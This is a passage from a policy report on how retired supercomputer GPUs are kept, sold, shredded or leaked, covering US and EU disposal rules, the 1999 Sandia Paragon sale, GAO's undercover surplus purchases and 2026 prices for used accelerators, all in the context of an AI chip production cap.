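A centre that owns its machine outright can also sell it privately. IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre in Ostrava, switched off its Salomon system in December 2021 but did not get rid of it until June 2024, partly because its purchase price of 270 million crowns made it administratively hard to write off. IT4Innovations' *Another Czech Supercomputer Ends in Silicon Heaven* (2024) reports that the centre sold the machine to an unnamed Dutch company and expected the buyer to refurbish part of it. The income roughly covered the cost of removal, transport and destroying the disks,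 so the centre had no financial reason to hurry. A cap that raised the value of used chips would give centres a reason to sell sooner, at least for machines with accelerators.

### What research centres do with their GPUs

The sale did not include the 192 A100s that HLRS added to Hawk in 2021 for AI work. HLRS took the main machine out of service in April 2025, but its *HPE Apollo 6500 Gen10 Plus (Hawk AI Expansion)* still lists the A100s as available to users for machine learning. The university computing centre in Leuven, Belgium, also considered keeping accelerators after retiring most of the ordinary processors in a cluster called Genius. VSC's *Genius decommissioning* sets out a plan to retire those processors in early 2026 while staff decided whether to keep the cluster's Nvidia P100s and V100s, models introduced in 2016 and 2017.

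Two centres are a small sample, but their behaviour is what one would expect if older accelerators stay useful longer than ordinary processors. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, told ITPro that large cloud companies also keep their older accelerators. They buy each new generation and move the previous one to other work, such as running services for customers. For a production cap, it is mildly reassuring that the research centres keep theirs, because an accelerator that stays in a research centre is not training models for somebody else. It also means that the largest stocks of working accelerators may not reach the secondary market until several years after their machines officially close.

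The fate of two much larger sets of GPUs, both from Piz Daint at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), is unknown. The machine had 5,704 nodes with one P100 each, according to CSCS's *Piz Daint*. Staff shut it down on 23 January 2025 with help from two HPE representatives, according to Giuffreda (2025), *Goodbye and thank you for your service!* HPE may have taken the machine back afterwards, but Giuffreda does not say so. In 2016, CSCS had installed the P100s to replace Piz Daint's earlier Nvidia GPUs, which were the same K20X model as Titan's. Giuffreda does not say where those went either.

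Blue Waters, at the University of Illinois, had 4,228 nodes with Nvidia GPUs, according to HPE. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications announced in *Historic Blue Waters Supercomputer Ceasing Operations* that the machine would stop work on 31 December 2021. The announcement listed the machine's scientific achievements but did not mention plans for the hardware. Together, Piz Daint and Blue Waters had almost 10,000 accelerators at retirement, far more than the 192 whose continued use HLRS has documented, so concluding that research centres usually keep their GPUs would be rash.

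### Why some machines survive and others do not

Secrecy explains less of the difference than one might expect. Centres are strict about storage even when the data are harmless. Broughton's centre had no high-security data but ground up its disks, PRObE refused all hard drives and flash memory, and IT4Innovations had Salomon's disks destroyed. These rules covered only the parts that held data, so the processors could go elsewhere. Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, gave away and lent unclassified machines on that basis. Secrecy seems to have led to the destruction of entire machines only when they were classified, as Sierra was.

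For open-science machines, it matters more how standard the parts are. Cheyenne's Xeons, Hawk's AMD processors and the memory from both machines fit servers that thousands of companies own, but Titan's custom-packaged GPUs did not.

Newer accelerators fall somewhere in between. Companies and universities around the world use A100s and H100s, so many systems could take them. But big machines increasingly cool their chips with liquid piped directly to them, and O'Grady expects this to make refurbishing so complex that few of HPE's competitors will manage it. HPE would benefit if he were right, so his forecast deserves some caution. Liquid cooling would be less of an obstacle to a company that trains large models than to a small buyer.

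Ownership affects who has a reason to look for a buyer. HPE kept the proceeds from Hawk and put them into its own operations, so it gained from every part it could sell. A laboratory that barely covers its removal costs has little to gain from looking for a buyer. But ownership cannot be the whole explanation, because Cray had the same incentive as HPE with Titan and still had GPUs shredded.

### Where public records stop

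The public record usually ends when a private company takes over the hardware. Cheyenne's winning bidder, Salomon's Dutch buyer and most of Hawk's new owners are anonymous. Gifts to public institutions are better documented because universities like to publicise them, but this depends on somebody choosing to write an article. The public record for Piz Daint and Blue Waters ends even earlier, at shutdown.

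Private records probably contain more information, because HPE tests each part and erases its data before selling it, and it could hardly do that without an inventory. If a few large refurbishers handle most retired supercomputers, officials could get much of the information they need from those companies. Officials would also need other governments to cooperate, because retired hardware sometimes crosses borders. Hawk's parts went from Germany to Scotland before HPE sold them, and Salomon went directly from a Czech university to a Dutch buyer.

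## Disposal rules and what audits found when they failed

US federal rules favor reusing retired government computers. The agency that owns one must offer it to other agencies, then to schools and similar bodies, then to paying customers. It may generally destroy the machine only if a sale would not cover the cost of looking after it. The same rules apply to government-owned machines that contractors operate, including those at most national laboratories. A production cap would raise the value of old accelerators, making it harder to justify destroying them under the present rules.

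### The route from laboratory to buyer

The current rules are in *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025), a December rewrite by the General Services Administration (GSA). GSA announced that it had eliminated 72 percent of the FMR, but it kept the order in which agencies must offer property.

Derecho, the climate supercomputer that replaced Cheyenne, has 328 A100s. If the National Science Foundation owns the machine, as it owned Yellowstone, it must first check whether any of its own programmes wants the chips when Derecho retires. It reports any unwanted chips to GSA as excess property, and other federal agencies can then claim them. GSA generally approves requests in the order they arrive, although an agency that wants equipment as it stands normally takes priority over one that wants it for parts. The recipient usually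 pays only for transport.

Exempt chips could leave scientific use as early as this stage, because the receiving agency must have an official purpose for them but not necessarily a scientific one. If Derecho's 328 chips had been exempt from a production cap, a defence agency could claim them all and train AI models on them without buying anything.

If no agency wants the chip, GSA declares it surplus, and state governments can pass it to universities, schools, hospitals and other eligible bodies. If it is still unclaimed, it goes to public sale, as Cheyenne did. The seller must advertise the sale, may let almost any adult bid, and normally accepts the highest valid offer. Sellers can attach conditions, conceivably including a ban on AI training, but the regulation does not require such a ban.

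An agency can decide to destroy the chip at any stage, but an official must first state in writing that it has no commercial value or that looking after it would cost more than a sale would bring in, and a second official who is not responsible for the equipment must approve. If the agency learns that somebody wants to buy the chip, GSA requires it to switch to a sale. Titan's GPUs might have qualified for destruction in 2019, when Cray could not resell them profitably, but an A100 under a tight cap almost certainly would not. A treaty that required laboratories to destroy their exempt chips would therefore conflict with the current regulation, and the United States would have to amend the regulation or grant exceptions.

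An agency that is replacing a machine may skip this sequence by trading the old one in to the supplier of the new one, so that the old machine never becomes excess property. Cray's removal of Titan resembles such a deal, since Cray also supplied Frontier. The 2025 rewrite ended the requirement for agencies to report these exchanges to GSA, so it will probably be harder to find out how many machines go back to manufacturers.

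Classified equipment is also exempt from GSA's screening, as is property that an agency has "determined to be sensitive for reasons of national security". A weapons laboratory therefore did not have to offer a machine like Sierra to anyone else. The exemption does not itself permit a laboratory to shred valuable equipment, so Livermore presumably relied on separate security rules for that. The category of sensitive property looks broad enough for an agency to include AI chips, which would keep them out of the usual offers without a new regulation.

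The regulation defines accountability as a complete audit trail from receipt to final disposition. A chip's trail ends when the agency sells it. Even before the sale, the standard reporting form allows many identical items on a single line, so GSA may know that an agency has 328 A100s without knowing which ones.

GSA is much stricter about some other goods. Agencies must report each excess aircraft with its serial number. If the new owner will not fly it, the agency removes the identification plate and returns the plate to GSA, which forwards it to the aviation regulator. Two additional employees must witness the destruction of a firearm. Agencies may sell controlled drugs only by sealed bid to buyers registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration, whose production quotas Al Ramiah and colleagues took as a model for AI chips. Officials could copy these existing procedures for accelerators.

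### Gifts to universities and equipment bought with grants

A university that receives a surplus chip through its state government must put it to use within a year and keep using it for another year, or give it back. The university may not use the chip commercially or acquire it to sell or trade. The state adds its own terms for any item that originally cost $5,000 or more. Until these restrictions expire, the university needs permission to sell, lend or dismantle the equipment, and the state must check that the university is using it properly. An accelerator removed from a donated server stays under the restrictions if it cost at least $5,000 when new.

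These conditions would only delay leakage, because the university gets full title when the period ends and can then sell the chip to an AI company. The wait might be only a year or two, unless the state sets a longer period.

Agencies can also give excess equipment to universities that hold their research grants. The agency normally has to pay the Treasury 25 percent of the original purchase price. For Cheyenne, which reportedly cost $30 million, the fee would have been $7.5 million, more than fifteen times its auction price. GSA waives the fee for scientific equipment that agencies transfer under the National Science Foundation's founding law, and the university then owns the equipment. Stanford probably received its part of Yellowstone by this route or a similar one.

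The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act provides an even more direct route by allowing the director of a federal laboratory to give excess research equipment to an educational or nonprofit organisation for scientific and technical education or research. The gift transfers ownership, and the act does not require the recipient to keep the equipment for any set period.

Many university clusters never belonged to the government. A university that buys accelerators with a federal grant generally owns them from the start, subject to the government-wide grant rule on equipment (2 CFR 200.313). The rule requires it to keep a record of each item, including a serial or other identification number, and to check the equipment against its records at least every two years. These records are much better than the ones GSA requires for surplus computers, but they end when the university disposes of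 the equipment.

When no federally supported project needs the equipment anymore, the university's duties depend on the equipment's current value. Since a 2024 revision, a university may keep or sell an item worth $10,000 or less without owing the government anything. If the item is worth more, the university may have to ask the funding agency for instructions, and the government is normally entitled to the same share of the proceeds as it contributed to the purchase. Some research grants waive these duties.

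The rule's effect depends on what counts as one item. Suppose a cluster has 100 servers worth $9,000 each. If the university recorded each server separately, it could sell all of them freely. If it recorded the cluster as a single item worth $900,000, the funding agency would have a say in its disposal and a claim on the money. In both cases the university could sell to an AI company, because the rule protects the government's investment and does not restrict what a buyer does with the equipment.

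### What data-erasure and export rules cover

The standard US guidance on erasing data is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines sanitization as making access to the data on a storage device infeasible for a given level of effort. The current revision (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced one from 2014. An organisation is supposed to choose a method according to how sensitive its information is. The software company Jetico lists the three methods as clear, purge and destroy. Clearing usually means overwriting the data with ordinary commands. Purging is meant to defeat laboratory recovery techniques as well, for instance by erasing the key to encrypted data. Destruction makes the storage device unusable.

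All three concern stored information, so a laboratory can usually satisfy the guidance by sanitizing the drives, without slowing the accelerator. A treaty inspector would therefore learn almost nothing about computing capacity from a certificate of sanitization.

Export controls do concern computing power, and they apply to used chips as well as new ones. Under the Commerce Department's October 2023 rules, a chip's score is its peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An A100 scores 4,992 (312 × 16), just above the main threshold of 4,800, so an exporter needs a licence to send one to China. A V100 scores 2,000. At that level the rules cover only chips with a density (score divided by area in square millimetres) of at least 3.2, and the V100's density is about 2.5 (2,000 ÷ 815). The AI-chip thresholds therefore cover the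 A100s in Derecho but not the V100s in Summit, although other export rules still keep V100s from sanctioned countries and certain buyers.

In 1999 Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, asked a law firm how export law applied to a supercomputer it had sold to a Californian company. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the Sale of a Paragon Supercomputer by Sandia National Laboratories* (1999) reports that the firm saw only two ways for a purely domestic sale to break export law. The seller might know that the buyer planned to export the machine illegally, or it might release controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, which counts as an export even if nothing leaves the country.

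Neither would apply if a laboratory sold its A100s to an American AI company. Later owners would still need a licence to export the chips, but they could resell them within the country without telling the government. Export controls therefore offer almost no protection against domestic leakage, and GSA's disposal rules do not fill the gap. GSA refers agencies with export-controlled items to a separate part of its regulation, which has only general instructions, such as obeying applicable laws and telling buyers about restrictions.

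### Europe's jointly owned machines

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a partnership of the European Union, participating countries and private members, owns several of Europe's largest supercomputers. One of them, Leonardo in Italy, has 13,824 A100-class accelerators. Under the partnership's 2021 founding regulation, its governing board decides what happens to each machine after a minimum period of service. The board may transfer the machine to the centre that hosts it, sell it to somebody else or decommission it. A host that takes over the machine must pay its residual value. If the board decommissions it, the partnership and the host share the cost.

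This gives European officials more freedom than their American counterparts. The board does not have to offer Leonardo to a series of public bodies first, and it can decommission the machine even if someone wants to buy it. If European governments joined a treaty that required destruction, they could probably comply through an ordinary board decision. But the regulation does not define decommissioning as destruction, and it lets a new owner resell the accelerators.

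The price could also give a host a strong reason to take ownership of the chips and sell them. If residual value means what is left after accounting depreciation, the host might pay very little for chips that a production cap had made expensive.

### The Paragon that Sandia sold and bought back

Sandia bought its Paragon from Intel in 1993 for $9.554 million and used it in nuclear weapons research. By 1997 the laboratory had a machine 15 times as powerful, the Paragon had become unreliable, and keeping it running would have cost nearly $3 million. Sandia offered it for sale in the summer of 1998 and rejected the only bid, which was $2,550. When it tried again that September, EHI Group USA, a company incorporated in California, bid $30,888, and Sandia accepted four days later.

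The sale covered 21 cabinets, the operating system and 34 manuals and sets of notes. Sandia's chief information officer said the machine would still be among the 100 fastest in the world once reassembled. Its theoretical speed was 95 times the export-control threshold at the time.

Sandia later learned that EHI's chief executive was a Chinese citizen, and in July 1999 it bought the Paragon back for $88,888. The Energy Secretary asked for an investigation. From July to October, inspectors interviewed officials at Sandia and the Energy Department and examined emails, the sale file and the rules that applied.

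Auditors found that Sandia had missed several safeguards. The Energy Department's property regulation at the time classed export-controlled equipment as high-risk, along with items such as weapon components. A laboratory had to assess the national security risks of such equipment and document the assessment before disposing of it. Earlier that year, Sandia's property administrator had asked a colleague about a different supercomputer. The colleague replied that it was export-controlled but not high-risk, a combination the regulation did not allow. The administrator applied the same answer to the Paragon supercomputer, and nobody made the assessment.

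Sandia also sold the machine 17 days before the deadline for other agencies to claim it, and left the required export warning out of the invitation to bid. Staff had removed and demagnetised the classified disks, but the buyer received about 130 disks labelled unclassified that had not been erased. A manager explained that erasing them would have made the Paragon worthless except as scrap or parts. The Energy Department later tried to read some of the disks but could not recover anything intelligible.

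According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, the basic weakness was that no senior official knew about the sale. A Sandia senior vice president called the sale "enormous stupidity" and said he would have refused it. His reaction suggests that the missing assessment mattered more than the missing paperwork, since EHI could still have bought the machine if Sandia had waited another 17 days and printed the right warning.

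The Energy Department's procurement director disputed the finding that Sandia's risk assessment had broken the regulation, and a separate departmental review disagreed with the inspectors about whether Sandia had followed the high-risk procedures. The inspectors replied that the Paragon was export-controlled and that export-controlled equipment was high-risk by definition. They seem to have read the regulation correctly, since Sandia's property administrator acknowledged the same thing.

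Sandia had several warnings before it acted. In July 1998, before the sale, EHI's chief executive asked Intel for Paragon parts and gave incorrect serial numbers. Intel stopped dealing with EHI the following month. In December, an Intel manager emailed Sandia that he suspected the parts were going to China. A Sandia employee forwarded the email to the property administrator that day, but Sandia treated it as unsupported speculation. The concern came up again in June 1999, and the official who considered reporting it to counterintelligence went on holiday without doing so. Sandia investigated in mid-July, after a television reporter called about a rumoured sale of a different supercomputer to China.

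Getting the Paragon back then took eight days. Sandia was lucky that one company still had the machine and was willing to sell. The inspectors reported no evidence that it had left the country, although the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Buys Back Computer Sold to Chinese Man* described EHI's owner as an exporter of American goods to China. Recovering the parts would have been much harder if EHI had sold them separately to dealers, as a buyer of standard GPUs could easily do. Such a buyer would also have less need to contact the manufacturer for rare parts, the kind of request that made Intel suspicious.

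The case shows how a laboratory with strict rules and security-conscious staff can still make a careless sale, but it is weaker evidence about today's practice. The inspectors made 14 recommendations, including that senior managers take part in decisions about high-risk equipment, and the Energy Department accepted them at least in part.

### Undercover purchases of military surplus

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested the Defense Department's disposal controls by trying to obtain equipment that the department was supposed to destroy or restrict (*DOD Excess Property*, 2006). One investigator opened an account with the department's sales contractor under a false identity. Others posed as defence contractor employees and visited two warehouses.

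The department relied on codes to keep sensitive equipment off the market. Each type of item has a code that shows whether staff must destroy it, remove certain parts or only warn the buyer about trade restrictions. GAO explained in a 2007 follow-up that staff were supposed to screen property against these codes before the contractor could list it on its website.

The investigators bought items including body armour plates, guided-missile test equipment and electronics. GAO paid $914 for the sensitive items, which had originally cost $461,427. One purchase, for $58, was a mixed lot of 591 items that included 82 microcircuits the department should have destroyed. The advertisement had mentioned only the 12 for the F-14 fighter. At the warehouses, staff helped the investigators load their van with equipment worth about $1.1 million, including six circuit cards for Navy computer systems.

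For some purchases, buyers had to submit an end-use certificate, a form stating who they are and what they will do with the goods. An official noticed that the investigator's details did not match any records and that he had no credit history. The investigator offered a plausible explanation and a fake utility bill, and the official approved the certificate. Officials relied on the false information already on file to approve his later applications. Asking buyers of used chips to promise not to train AI models would do little to prevent leakage if officials cannot establish who made the promise.

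GAO traced the failures to several points in the process. Military units and supply depots had entered the wrong codes or mixed restricted items into lots with ordinary ones. Neither warehouse staff nor the sales contractor had checked the codes on arrival. In one case, the label on a box listed optical prisms subject only to trade controls, although the stock number showed that the department had to destroy them. The box actually contained lenses, which the department also had to destroy.

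The same kind of mistake could happen with accelerators. AI chips are on the Commerce Department's control list, and the Defense Department's code for items on that list does not require destruction. If a treaty required destruction only for exempt chips, a warehouse might hold two identical A100s with different codes, and a clerk could send the exempt one to auction by mistake.

The investigators identified 216 sales of sensitive equipment between November 2005 and June 2006, in which at least 79 buyers received 2,669 items. They also saw 113 items that the department or its contractor had apparently withdrawn after noticing a wrong code. By those figures, staff caught only about 4 percent of the errors. But the figures leave out sensitive items that staff had correctly destroyed before they reached the sales site, so the true failure rate could be far lower. GAO thought it had probably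 undercounted the improper sales, because its tests were short and covered only what the investigators happened to observe.

The Paragon inspection does not show how often retired equipment reaches the wrong buyer either, because it began with a sale that had already gone wrong. To measure that rate, auditors would have to pick disposals at random and trace each item to its current owner. No such audit of research computers appears to exist.

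### Shredding the F-14s

The F-14 parts were especially sensitive because Iran, which had bought the fighter before its 1979 revolution, was the only other country that flew it. During GAO's tests, the department was already changing the codes for all F-14 parts, and a tail-fin panel the investigators had hoped to buy disappeared from sale. In 2007 the department suspended all sales of F-14 parts and had contractors shred retired aircraft. Congress banned sales of the parts in January 2008, with an exception for museums.

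Shredding whole F-14s meant that nobody had to sort thousands of parts correctly. A clerk could no longer release a restricted microcircuit by entering the wrong code, because nobody was supposed to sell any F-14 part. The same approach would make a destruction rule for exempt accelerators easier to enforce, especially if the rule covered every accelerator in a retired machine, whatever its model or condition.

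The US Navy gave up little by destroying F-14 parts, because it had retired its last F-14s in 2006. Destroying retired accelerators would be a greater loss, because universities and other laboratories could still use them, especially if a cap had made new ones scarce. The requirement would also have to take effect before any accelerators were sold, since the department could not shred the F-14 parts it had already sold.

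## Prices of used accelerators, with and without access to new chips

Under US disposal rules, whether a laboratory may shred an unclassified accelerator depends largely on its resale value. In 2026, used accelerators ranged in price from about $100 for a V100, the model in Summit and Sierra, to around $26,000 for an H100. Shortages can raise these prices quickly. In China, where American export controls and Chinese import restrictions both cut supply, the price of servers with A100s, a 2020 model, roughly tripled in a few months. A production cap would probably raise A100 prices too, but its effect on V100 prices is much less certain.

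### Why a V100 costs $100

The V100 cost more than $10,000 when it was new. By 2026, the version with 16 gigabytes of memory sold for about $100 on eBay and the 32-gigabyte version for $400 to $500, according to Mujtaba in *NVIDIA's V100, An 8-Year Old GPU, Now Sells for $100*. At $100 each, Summit's original 27,648 V100s would have raised about $2.8 million. The actual total would probably have been lower, because selling so many at once would push the price down.

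The $100 V100s are cheap partly because they are awkward to install. Nvidia made the V100 both as a card for a standard expansion slot and as a board for a special socket called SXM2, which supplies power and connects the GPU directly to its neighbours. The $100 chips, like those in Summit, need the SXM2 socket, which ordinary PCs don't have.

Mujtaba describes how the YouTube channel Hardware Haven got a V100 working in a desktop computer. The card needed an adapter with its own power connectors. It also needed a fan, because a V100 has only a large heatsink and relies on the air that a server blows through its case. The tester attached a fan to a 3D-printed duct. These parts brought the total to slightly over $200.

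The V100 performed very well for its price. It ran gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI language model with about 20 billion parameters, at around 130 tokens per second, compared with about 90 for AMD's much newer RX 7800 XT gaming card. On one of Google's Gemma models, the V100 was 42 percent faster than Nvidia's RTX 3060.

An AI company that wanted thousands of V100s could not practically do the same. Adapters and fans would double the cost of the chips, and the company would still have to buy computers to plug them into. Buying complete servers would avoid those costs, but Summit's servers need water cooling.

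### Running a model and training one

Hardware Haven ran a finished model on one card, which is much easier than training a model on thousands of cards. To run a model, a chip needs to hold only the parameters and some working data. OpenAI compressed most of gpt-oss-20b to about four bits per parameter so that it would fit in 16 gigabytes.

Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips have to store the parameters, the calculated changes to them, a high-precision copy, and running averages that steady the updates. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 gigabytes, which would fill seven 16-gigabyte V100s before they stored any intermediate results. This is largely why the RedPajama team had to split its model into twelve stages on Summit.

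Training also depends on fast links between chips. A V100's direct links carry up to 300 gigabytes per second in total, compared with about 32 through a standard slot of the same period. A simple adapter leaves the direct links unconnected. V100s that a dealer has removed and sold singly are therefore worth much less for training than they were in Summit, even though their peak speed hasn't changed.

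Nvidia's programming toolkit, CUDA, also stopped supporting the V100's generation with version 13 in 2025. Owners can keep using older versions, but they will increasingly have to adapt new AI software themselves.

### What A100s and H100s sell for

A100 prices are harder to establish, because most published figures come from companies that trade in used hardware. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) put the used price at $2,800 to $4,500 in April 2026, compared with $10,000 to $15,000 new in 2023. In August, *The market behind AI hardware*, from the trading platform Stoa, showed $9,490 for an A100 with 80 gigabytes and $25,860 for an H100. The A100 also came in a 40-gigabyte version, which may explain some of the gap between the two used A100 prices, and prices may have risen between April and August. Stoa labels the price levels in its quotation tool as illustrative,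 so its figures are not records of sales.

An eBay listing from October falls between the two. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* reports that Core 4 Solutions was offering a decommissioned cluster with 9,600 A100s for $59.7 million. That is an asking price of about $6,200 per A100, though it also covers 4,200 processors, the memory, the network cards and shipping.

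| Accelerator | Price in 2026 | Source | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | about $100 | Mujtaba | about $800 |
| V100, 32 GB | $400–500 | Mujtaba | $3,200–4,000 |
| A100 | $2,800–4,500 (April) | Standard Mobile Company | $8,900–14,300 |
| A100 in a complete cluster | about $6,200 (October, asking price) | Tom's Hardware | about $19,700 |
| A100, 80 GB | $9,490 (August) | Stoa | about $30,100 |
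| H100 | $25,860 (August) | Stoa | $25,860 |

For the same peak arithmetic rate, a 16-gigabyte V100 costs about a thirtieth as much as an H100. Some of that gap reflects the V100's higher electricity use, but memory also matters a lot, since the 32-gigabyte V100 costs four or five times as much as the 16-gigabyte one. By the same measure, the A100's price is much closer to the H100's and may be higher.

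These prices are high enough to change how a laboratory would treat a retired machine. The 328 A100s in Derecho would sell for between $0.9 million and $3.1 million, about two to six times the price of all of Cheyenne. The AMD MI250X accelerators used in Frontier also have a resale market. Standard Mobile Company says they are available in volume at 30 to 40 percent of their original price.

Neither machine has retired yet. If Derecho runs for seven years, as Cheyenne did, it will shut down around 2030, when the A100 will be a ten-year-old model. The V100 was only about nine years old when it sold for $100. Derecho's chips will therefore probably sell for less than A100s do today, unless a cap or some other shortage slows the decline in prices.

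There seems to be demand for large lots. When the marketplace Compute Exchange began handling used A100s and H100s in July 2026, it said buyers had asked for anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). The top of that range would cover every accelerator in a machine the size of Summit. But the company has an interest in making its market look busy, and the requests may not lead to purchases.

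### Memory as salvage

A retired supercomputer also contains a lot of ordinary memory, which was the only part of Titan that the recycler sold for reuse. Memory has since become scarce. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* describes a shortage that is raising costs throughout the AI hardware market. The shortage affects both the removable modules used by a computer's main processors and the high-bandwidth memory inside accelerators.

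The shortage should make old machines more valuable, but it's unclear by how much, because no 2026 prices for used server memory have been found. Cheyenne had 313 terabytes of memory, so each extra dollar per gigabyte would have added $313,000 to its value, about two-thirds of its auction price. Most of Summit's nodes had 512 gigabytes each in removable modules, or about 2.4 million gigabytes in all. The same increase would add $2.4 million, almost as much as all its V100s would sell for at $100 each.

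Memory matters much less for the cluster on eBay. HardverFokusz.hu's *AI szuperszámítógépet árulnak az eBay-en* (2026) gives its total memory as 1.4 petabytes, so an extra dollar per gigabyte would be worth $1.4 million, or a little over 2 percent of the asking price.

Higher memory prices could also keep some accelerators from being shredded. If a recycler already opens every node to take out the memory, it costs less to remove the GPUs as well. High-bandwidth memory is in the same package as the GPU and is impractical to remove, so a shortage of it makes the whole accelerator more valuable.

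### The dispute over old chips

Investors have argued about how long accelerators stay useful because it affects the reported profits of the companies that own them. A company that spreads the cost of a chip over six years reports higher profits at first than one that spreads it over three. Michael Burry, an investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, estimated in November 2025 that large technology companies would record $176 billion too little of this cost between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that older chips move on to less demanding work and keep their value.

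Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, disputed Nvidia's reply that December in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. He accepted that old chips would find buyers but thought there would be too few of them to support high prices. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data centre hardware a year, and most businesses rent AI services instead of running their own chips. Anyone buying a used H100 also needs power, cooling and experts, so the potential buyers are mostly the companies that have old chips to sell. Standard Mobile Company's estimate of the resale market is consistent with his view, valuing the GPUs that AI upgrades displaced in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion, less than 4 percent of those annual sales.

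Kshirsagar also argued that new chips make old ones uneconomic to run, even if they still work. A data centre has a limited supply of electricity, so if a new chip earns several times as much per kilowatt, the owner loses money by leaving the old one plugged in. He cited rental prices as evidence that this was already happening. H100s had once rented for over $8 an hour, but by 17 December 2025 they rented for $2.10 and A100s for $1.35. He thought these rates covered little more than running costs.

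In *What happens to old AI chips?*, Ma (2025) reported the same month that analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro held the opposite view. They expected demand for running models to grow much faster than demand for training, and argued that a larger number of older chips can often run models as well as a few new ones. Software improvements had also made the A100 two to three times faster than at its launch. As an example, they cited Google, which was still running seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, at full capacity.

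The Google example is weaker evidence for resale than it looks, because Google already has the buildings, staff and software for its old TPUs and only has to earn back the cost of running them. A buyer of used chips also has to pay for the chips, transport and installation. But the example suggests that a research centre with its own staff and data centre could get good use out of old accelerators for longer than six to eight years.

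Prices in 2026 have mostly been consistent with Alpine Macro's view. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that H100s rented for $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22 percent in a month. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. Depending on the measure, H100s cost roughly 30 to 70 percent more to rent than in December 2025. Rental prices rose again in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

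The A100 has also held its value well. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has signed an A100 contract that runs into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Its chief executive said in August that older models were renting for at least as much as they did years ago. CoreWeave has a strong incentive to tell investors this, but the contract means that at least one customer expects to want A100s when the model is nine years old.

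Kshirsagar's reasoning may still be right, because it assumed a plentiful supply of better chips, and they were scarce in 2026. 정 attributes the rise in H100 rents to companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer models. *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (MPAK, 2026) reports that even the newer B200 was selling for more in September than at its launch a year earlier. The open market was therefore already short of chips in 2026, and its prices are probably higher than a laboratory would get in a normal year.

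The V100 fits Kshirsagar's account better. A used one costs about 1 percent of its original price, and GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* showed one renting for as little as 5.3 cents an hour in September. That offer wasn't typical, since the same list had an H100 for 16 cents. But companies that could not get new chips have evidently preferred to pay more for H100s and A100s than to buy up V100s.

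### China, where supply closed

The United States has barred Nvidia's best AI chips from China since 2022, so Chinese prices give some idea of what used accelerators are worth when new ones are hard to get. In 2023, two vendors in Shenzhen were asking $20,000 for an A100, about twice the usual price, according to TechSpot, which cites Reuters. By 2024, however, so many chips were reaching China that renting a server with eight A100s cost less there ($6 an hour) than in the United States (about $10), according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*.

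In 2025 Chinese companies bought more used hardware after regulators in China discouraged them from buying the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the American rules. Li's *China reportedly turning to second-hand Nvidia A100, H100 GPUs after H20 ban* reports that large volumes of retired equipment then began arriving from abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* reports that companies stripped down A100s and H100s and rebuilt them into cheap systems for running models. Buyers accepted that the refurbished boards were less reliable. The used chips were attractive because a new H20 was three to nearly seven times slower than an H100 at AI work.

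Supply then tightened as American authorities stepped up enforcement at the end of 2025 and Chinese customs officers blocked the H200, a more powerful chip that the US government had approved for export. According to Tom's Hardware, chip traders told the Financial Times that the price of an A100 server had risen from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 yuan.

Newer hardware also became more expensive, but not by as much. OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*, which summarises the Financial Times article, reports that a server with eight B300s, among Nvidia's newest chips, went from 4 million to more than 8 million yuan in six months. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* reports that Reuters separately found a price of about 7 million yuan in April. The general rise is credible because two news organisations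 agree on it. The A100 figure has less support, since it comes only from the Financial Times and 600,000 yuan is the top of a range.

A worldwide shortage may have caused some of the increase in A100 prices in China. If each server had eight A100s and a dollar bought about seven yuan, the price per chip there rose from about $3,600 to $10,700, including a share of the server. The lower figure is within Standard Mobile Company's range for April, and the higher one is not far above Stoa's August price. The Standard Mobile and Stoa prices are consistent with a worldwide shortage, but they are too uncertain to show how much A100 prices rose outside China.

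Rents are better evidence of a local effect because the same hardware can be compared in China and the United States. Chinese rents for A100 servers were 40 percent below American ones in 2024. The Financial Times found that by 2026, GPU rents in China matched or exceeded those in the United States. A worldwide shortage could have raised rents in both countries, but it would not by itself have removed the Chinese discount.

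A US rule change on 16 November 2026 stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that B300 rents in China then rose by nearly 10 percent. In the United States, they fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. Prices for the same chip moved in opposite directions, but over only two weeks, and rental prices are volatile.

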